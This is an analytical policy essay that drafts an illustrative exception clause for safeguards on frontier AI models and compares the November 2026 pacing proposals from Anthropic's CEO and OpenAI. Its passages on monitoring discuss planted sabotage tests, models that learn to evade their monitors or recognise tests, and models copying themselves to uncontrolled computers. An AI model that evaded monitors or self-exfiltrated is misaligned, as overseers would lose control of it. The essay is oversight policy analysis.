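An exception clause for this rule could read as follows. The numbers only illustrate which quantities a drafter has to set, and no regulator has tried them.

1. The developer may deploy the model without a listed safeguard only if the national cybersecurity agency confirms in writing either that attackers can exploit a severe flaw in widely used software, or that an attack has disrupted an essential service such as power or hospitals. The agency must also confirm that no model with full safeguards can do the repair. No other ground counts.
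2. A risk officer who reports to the board, and whose pay does not depend on sales or launch dates, must approve the request. So must an outside reviewer whom the regulator appoints.
3. At most 200 vetted people may use the model under the exception, and only for the repair. Everyone who has ever had access under it counts toward the 200.
4. The exception ends after 30 days. The regulator, which takes no part in the first approval, may renew it once for up to 30 more.
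5. A developer and its affiliates may use at most 60 exception days in any twelve months. Two exceptions that run at once use two days for each day.
6. The developer must first put a named substitute in place for each missing safeguard. It may never switch off its logs, the protection of the model's weights or its means of cutting off access.
7. Within three days the developer must publish the ground, the missing safeguards, their substitutes, the number of users, the end date and the days left in its budget. It may withhold technical details that would help attackers for up to 90 days, but the reviewer sees them at once.
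8. By the end date the developer must restore the safeguards or end the users' access. The reviewer checks this within seven days, and no new exception can begin until then.
9. If the developer exceeds a ceiling or an end date, access ends at once and the developer loses the use of this clause for twelve months. Its next release above the threshold also moves back three days for each day of overrun. Nobody may waive these consequences.

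Both grounds depend on an outside agency, so the developer cannot qualify by argument alone. The word "severe" needs a definition because ordinary flaws are common. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The agency could require a score of at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws and at least a million affected machines.

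Requiring two approvals blocks a larger share of unsound requests than of sound ones. If each approver grants 90 percent of sound requests and 30 percent of unsound ones, and they judge independently, 81 percent of the sound requests pass but only 9 percent of the unsound ones. The benefit largely disappears if the outside reviewer relies on the risk officer's summary, because the two will then make the same mistakes.

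The ceiling on users limits the risk that one of them misuses the model or loses control of an account. If the chance of this is 0.1 percent per person, the chance that it happens to at least one user is 18 percent with 200 users and 86 percent with 2,000. Even 200 users is not a safe number, so the clause also requires logs and a way to cut off access.

Sixty days is about 16 percent of a year. A full renewal uses the whole budget, so the developer has a reason to finish early and keep some days in reserve. The budget covers a rolling twelve months because a calendar-year budget would allow 60 days before New Year and 60 after it, or 120 in a row.

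As in Lohmann's model, the delay imposed for an overrun has to outweigh the benefit of the overrun, even though outsiders will miss some overruns. If they detect half of them, a penalty of three days' delay for each extra day sets the developer back an average of one and a half days per extra day. A regulator would be tempted to avoid imposing a much harsher penalty, though it might look stronger.

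These bounds don't constrain a developer that can rewrite the clause when it becomes inconvenient, so the clause belongs in a law or a license. A company that puts it in its own framework could at least promise that any looser version will take effect 90 days after publication and will never apply to existing models.

### Defenders need the model

Suppose researchers discover a severe flaw in a data-compression program that runs on millions of servers. Programmers have to try to exploit the flaw to test a repair, but the model's filter blocks their requests for help. The national agency confirms the flaw and both approvers sign. The developer then opens the model to the program's 30 maintainers and to 170 security engineers at companies that run it. They finish in 20 days, which leaves 40 days in the budget.

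This case meets the listed grounds because the agency can confirm the flaw, but the ceiling on users may still be too low. Two hundred people can repair one shared program, and everyone else can install the repaired version without using the model. But if thousands of hospitals and factories have modified the program, each needs its own repair, and most would have to wait. A higher ceiling would help them but would also increase the chance of misuse.

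The clause works badly if such flaws become routine. A model above this threshold is good at finding flaws, so its developer can help create grounds for an exception just by running it. If one qualifying flaw turned up each month and each took 20 days of work, defenders would need 240 days a year, and the budget would run out after the third flaw.

Raising the budget to 240 days would make the exception the norm. It would be better to change the rule openly and add vetted access for defenders to the listed safeguards, much as OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. When the budget runs out, the regulator can at least see that the rule needs changing.

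### A competitor releases a model with weak safeguards

Now suppose a competitor releases a similar model whose filter is easy to evade. The developer wants to drop its own filter for 50 million customers, arguing that attackers already have what they need. A competitor's conduct isn't on the list of grounds, so the request fails without anyone having to estimate how much risk the developer would add.

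The competitor's release can still lead indirectly to an exception. If attackers use the weak model to find a severe flaw and the agency confirms it, the developer can ask for an exception to help defenders repair the flaw. The exception would cover up to 200 people working on the repair, and the filter would stay on for everyone else.

The clause may be too strict here. If the competitor has published its weights and attackers everywhere use them, the filter may protect very few people while it obstructs many honest programmers. The developer would have to ask the regulator to change the safeguard for all companies, which could take months.

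The developer would also be tempted to quietly reclassify its model as below the threshold, on the grounds that the model adds little to what anyone can download. A threshold with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents this.

### A government wants access and secrecy

Suppose an intelligence agency wants 40 analysts to use the model without its filter for 30 days to repair the compression flaw in the government's own networks, and it forbids the developer to tell anyone. The ground is genuine and the request is within every ceiling, but the developer also has a duty to publish. It may withhold technical details for 90 days, but it may not hide the exception itself, so the agency can't have the exception if it insists on complete secrecy.

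The agency could reasonably object that even a short notice could reveal something to an enemy. The clause could let a reviewer with a security clearance approve a delayed notice, as long as the developer still publishes its remaining budget each month. If the public notices account for 20 days and the developer has used 50, outsiders know that 30 days went to something secret. They couldn't judge whether that use was justified, but they could ask their legislature to find out.

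If the government can legally order the developer to provide access, the clause fails. A company's policy does not override such an order, and the order may forbid disclosure. Only a statute that binds the agencies could prevent this, and legislators who fear an attack may prefer not to pass one. The clause has the same weakness if the agency wants to use the model to attack other countries. The list doesn't include that use, but the developer might not keep refusing for long.

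### Thresholds that should have no exception

The model clause already allows no exceptions to three duties, which are to keep logs, protect the weights and maintain a means of cutting off access. If a developer could suspend any of these, it might be unable to end the exception on time, or nobody could show that it had done so.

An end date and a return path limit the harm only if someone can reverse the exception. Suppose access without full safeguards carries a 0.1 percent chance of disaster each month. A 30-day exception then adds 0.1 percent. If the developer publishes the weights instead, copies stay in circulation, and the chance of disaster over ten years reaches 11 percent. That figure may be too high, since the monthly risk would probably fall as defenses improved, but no approver could end the risk.

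By this test, there should be no exception to a rule against publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, or to a rule against letting a model copy itself to computers its developer does not control.

Irreversibility alone would rule out too many exceptions, because every death is irreversible and almost any exception carries some risk of death. A second test comes from human rights law. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, lets a state set aside some of its obligations in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must officially proclaim the emergency, take only the measures that the situation strictly requires, and immediately inform the other parties to the treaty.

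Article 4 also lists rights that a state may not set aside even in a public emergency, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, protection against retroactive criminal laws, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

The list also includes the right not to be imprisoned merely for failing to fulfill a contract. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 2001 that this right is included because it can never become necessary to suspend it in an emergency. Irreversibility does not explain its inclusion, since a state can release a prisoner.

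Publishing a model's weights fails both tests. Nobody can undo it, and it is hard to think of an emergency that requires it, because defenders can use the model through the developer's servers, or on guarded machines if they have no connection. By contrast, an emergency could well require programmers to use a model without its filter, and the developer can turn the filter back on.

A rule without exceptions has to be narrow, or people will break it. The treaty forbids only "arbitrary" killing, so the definition of "arbitrary" deals with hard cases such as self-defense. A ban on publishing weights would need to define "publishing" with similar care, for instance by settling whether a developer may store a copy with a cloud company. Drafters should examine such definitions as closely as they would an exception.

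US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much broader ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. The act would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

Losing control of such a system could well be irreversible. People disagree about whether an emergency could ever require one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. The definition would also matter a great deal, because models already exceed people at some intellectual tasks but not others.

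Neither test gives a clear answer when inaction could also cause irreversible harm, for example if only a forbidden step could stop another system from doing permanent damage. Waiting usually preserves the option of acting later, which favors the ban, but it doesn't preserve that option if the damage is hours away. A government that acted anyway would break the rule and face the penalty, as in Halac and Yared's model. Keeping the penalty may still be safer than making an exception for such cases, because many developers could persuade themselves that they had to act.

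### Two proposals from November 30

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's leaders published separate plans for limits on the most advanced models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI's plan came out hours after Amodei's.

| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| What the plan limits | How far AI may exceed human abilities | Training, internal use and release of models at or near the frontier |
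| Measure | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations | Capability levels, each with matching safety standards |
| Who could let a developer go further | No named body | A government authority, which could block a model |
| Evidence | A demonstration of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring | Risk assessments, and tests by agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Built-in delay | None | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one |

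#### OpenAI's adjustable limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does not name anyone who could raise a limit or specify who would judge whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient. It describes how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer", and acknowledges that applying shared standards will take some judgment.

Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had gone a little further in an essay on November 22. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he wants developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before crossing each threshold. Agreeing in advance would stop a developer from choosing its standard after seeing its results. But if only developers took part, every approver would also be an applicant, as when EU governments voted on one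 another's requests to borrow for defense.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants evidence that developers can still monitor their models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. This is the most testable part of the plan, since an outside reviewer could plant 100 attempts at sabotage and count how many the monitors catch.

The reasons for raising a limit are much looser. OpenAI accepts confidence in safety techniques, which is hard to test, and growth in human capabilities. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI assistants, each new model raises the human level and with it the limit on the next model, just as a bank's limit keeps rising if each exception is measured from the level of the last one. Measuring what people can do without AI would prevent this.

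The post also doesn't mention any reason for lowering a limit. If a developer discovered that its models had learned to evade their monitors, the limit should presumably return to its last safe level until someone had fixed the monitoring.

#### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei describes his plan as "an early outline" of possible legislation. Unlike OpenAI's, it gives the decision to someone other than the developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his proposal that the government be able to block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret.

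InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes another of his principles as a power to block a model that passes certain capability limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a similar account. Neither gives a figure for the limits.

A power to block usually leaves the burden of proof with the government. If the tests are inconclusive, nobody has shown that the risk is unacceptable, so the AI model goes ahead. Under the model clause, the developer has to qualify before going ahead. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system, which it attributes to Amodei, that would also put the burden on the developer. Once its model reached a defined threshold, the developer would need evidence of specific safety properties.

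The grounds for blocking a model matter as much as the burden. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points to a bill that the industry drafted in October. Common Dreams reports that he calls it the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. It would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. A model that thieves might steal and misuse a year later would probably not meet that test. Amodei now promises to make his principles one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills. The next bill it supports will be better evidence of its priorities than the essay.

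The waiting period is the most definite part of the plan. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. Mynavi News reports that the responsible agency could extend the wait, so its discretion would favor caution.

A fixed wait caps how often a new model can help build the next, at about six times a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This makes little difference to a company that takes a year to build each model, but a lot to one that takes a week. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right about speeds below the cap, since a company that builds two models a year could triple its pace before a 60-day wait alone stopped it from speeding up further.

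Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it later. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improvement might take six more model generations to reach a decisive level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

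The wording of Anthropic's commitment is also loose. In the passage Häggström quotes, the company promises not to use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Outsiders cannot easily check what research is aimed at, and some projects have two aims. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research during the wait, so the boundary between that research and capabilities research will matter.

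The 14-day wait also begins when training ends, so the wording doesn't cover unfinished versions of the model. A law could extend the wait to them and require the developer to list its permitted safety projects beforehand.

### Objections to the model clause

A serious attack may spread faster than a national agency and two approvers can act. A drafter could let the developer give 50 users access for 72 hours on its risk officer's signature alone, while the agency and the outside reviewer decide. If either refused, access would end and the three days would count as nine against the budget. These numbers are illustrative too, but some penalty is necessary, or developers would treat every request as urgent.

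The budget is harder to reconcile with emergencies. If emergencies occur at random, averaging one a year, and each needs 30 days, three or more will occur in about 8 percent of years, and defenders in the third would get nothing. At an average of three a year, this would happen in 58 percent of years. Nobody knows the frequency, so the legislature should be able to add days by a public vote and should revise the budget after a few years of records.

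Developers could also try to get more from the budget than intended. A developer with three subsidiaries might claim 60 days for each, so the clause counts affiliates together. If the ceiling applied only to current users, a developer could admit a new group of 200 every week and reach about 1,700 people in 60 days. Some developers might come to regard the 60 days as theirs to use, as a mortgage lender can with its quota. But they can use spare days only if a flaw or attack is confirmed, and because the twelve-month period is rolling, they face no year-end deadline to use them.

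An exception clause cannot correct a bad measurement of the threshold itself. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

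In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework to comply with California's law and another as its own policy.

This objection is stronger against the threshold than against the exception, because a reviewer can check the exception's limits by counting users and days in the developer's logs, without knowing how dangerous the model is. For the threshold, a drafter can at least decide whether uncertainty counts against the developer. Suppose monitors must catch 95 percent of sabotage attempts, and they catch 95 of 100 planted ones. The true rate could plausibly be from 89 to 98 percent. If the rule requires the low end of that range to reach 95 percent, the monitors would have to catch all 100, or do nearly as well in a much longer test.

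Stricter statistics would not help if the model could recognize the planted attempts as tests. A general halt to development would avoid some of these problems, but someone would still have to decide which models it covered.

Developers outside the reach of the law might also gain on those who obey it. InfoCom notes that President Trump has argued for milder rules by citing the danger that China will catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse models and algorithms to steal.

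This effect would probably be partial. Suppose a Chinese developer gets half its progress from copying American work, and a rule slows American developers by 10 percent. The Chinese developer slows by 5 percent, so over a year it gains about 18 days on the Americans, compared with about 36 if it copied nothing. Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centers and guarding models against theft.

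The model clause should cost American developers less than a general slowdown, because it restricts deployment without safeguards but does not restrict training. They would still lose sales while they built the safeguards. An American company that adopted the clause before Congress required it would bear that loss alone. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.
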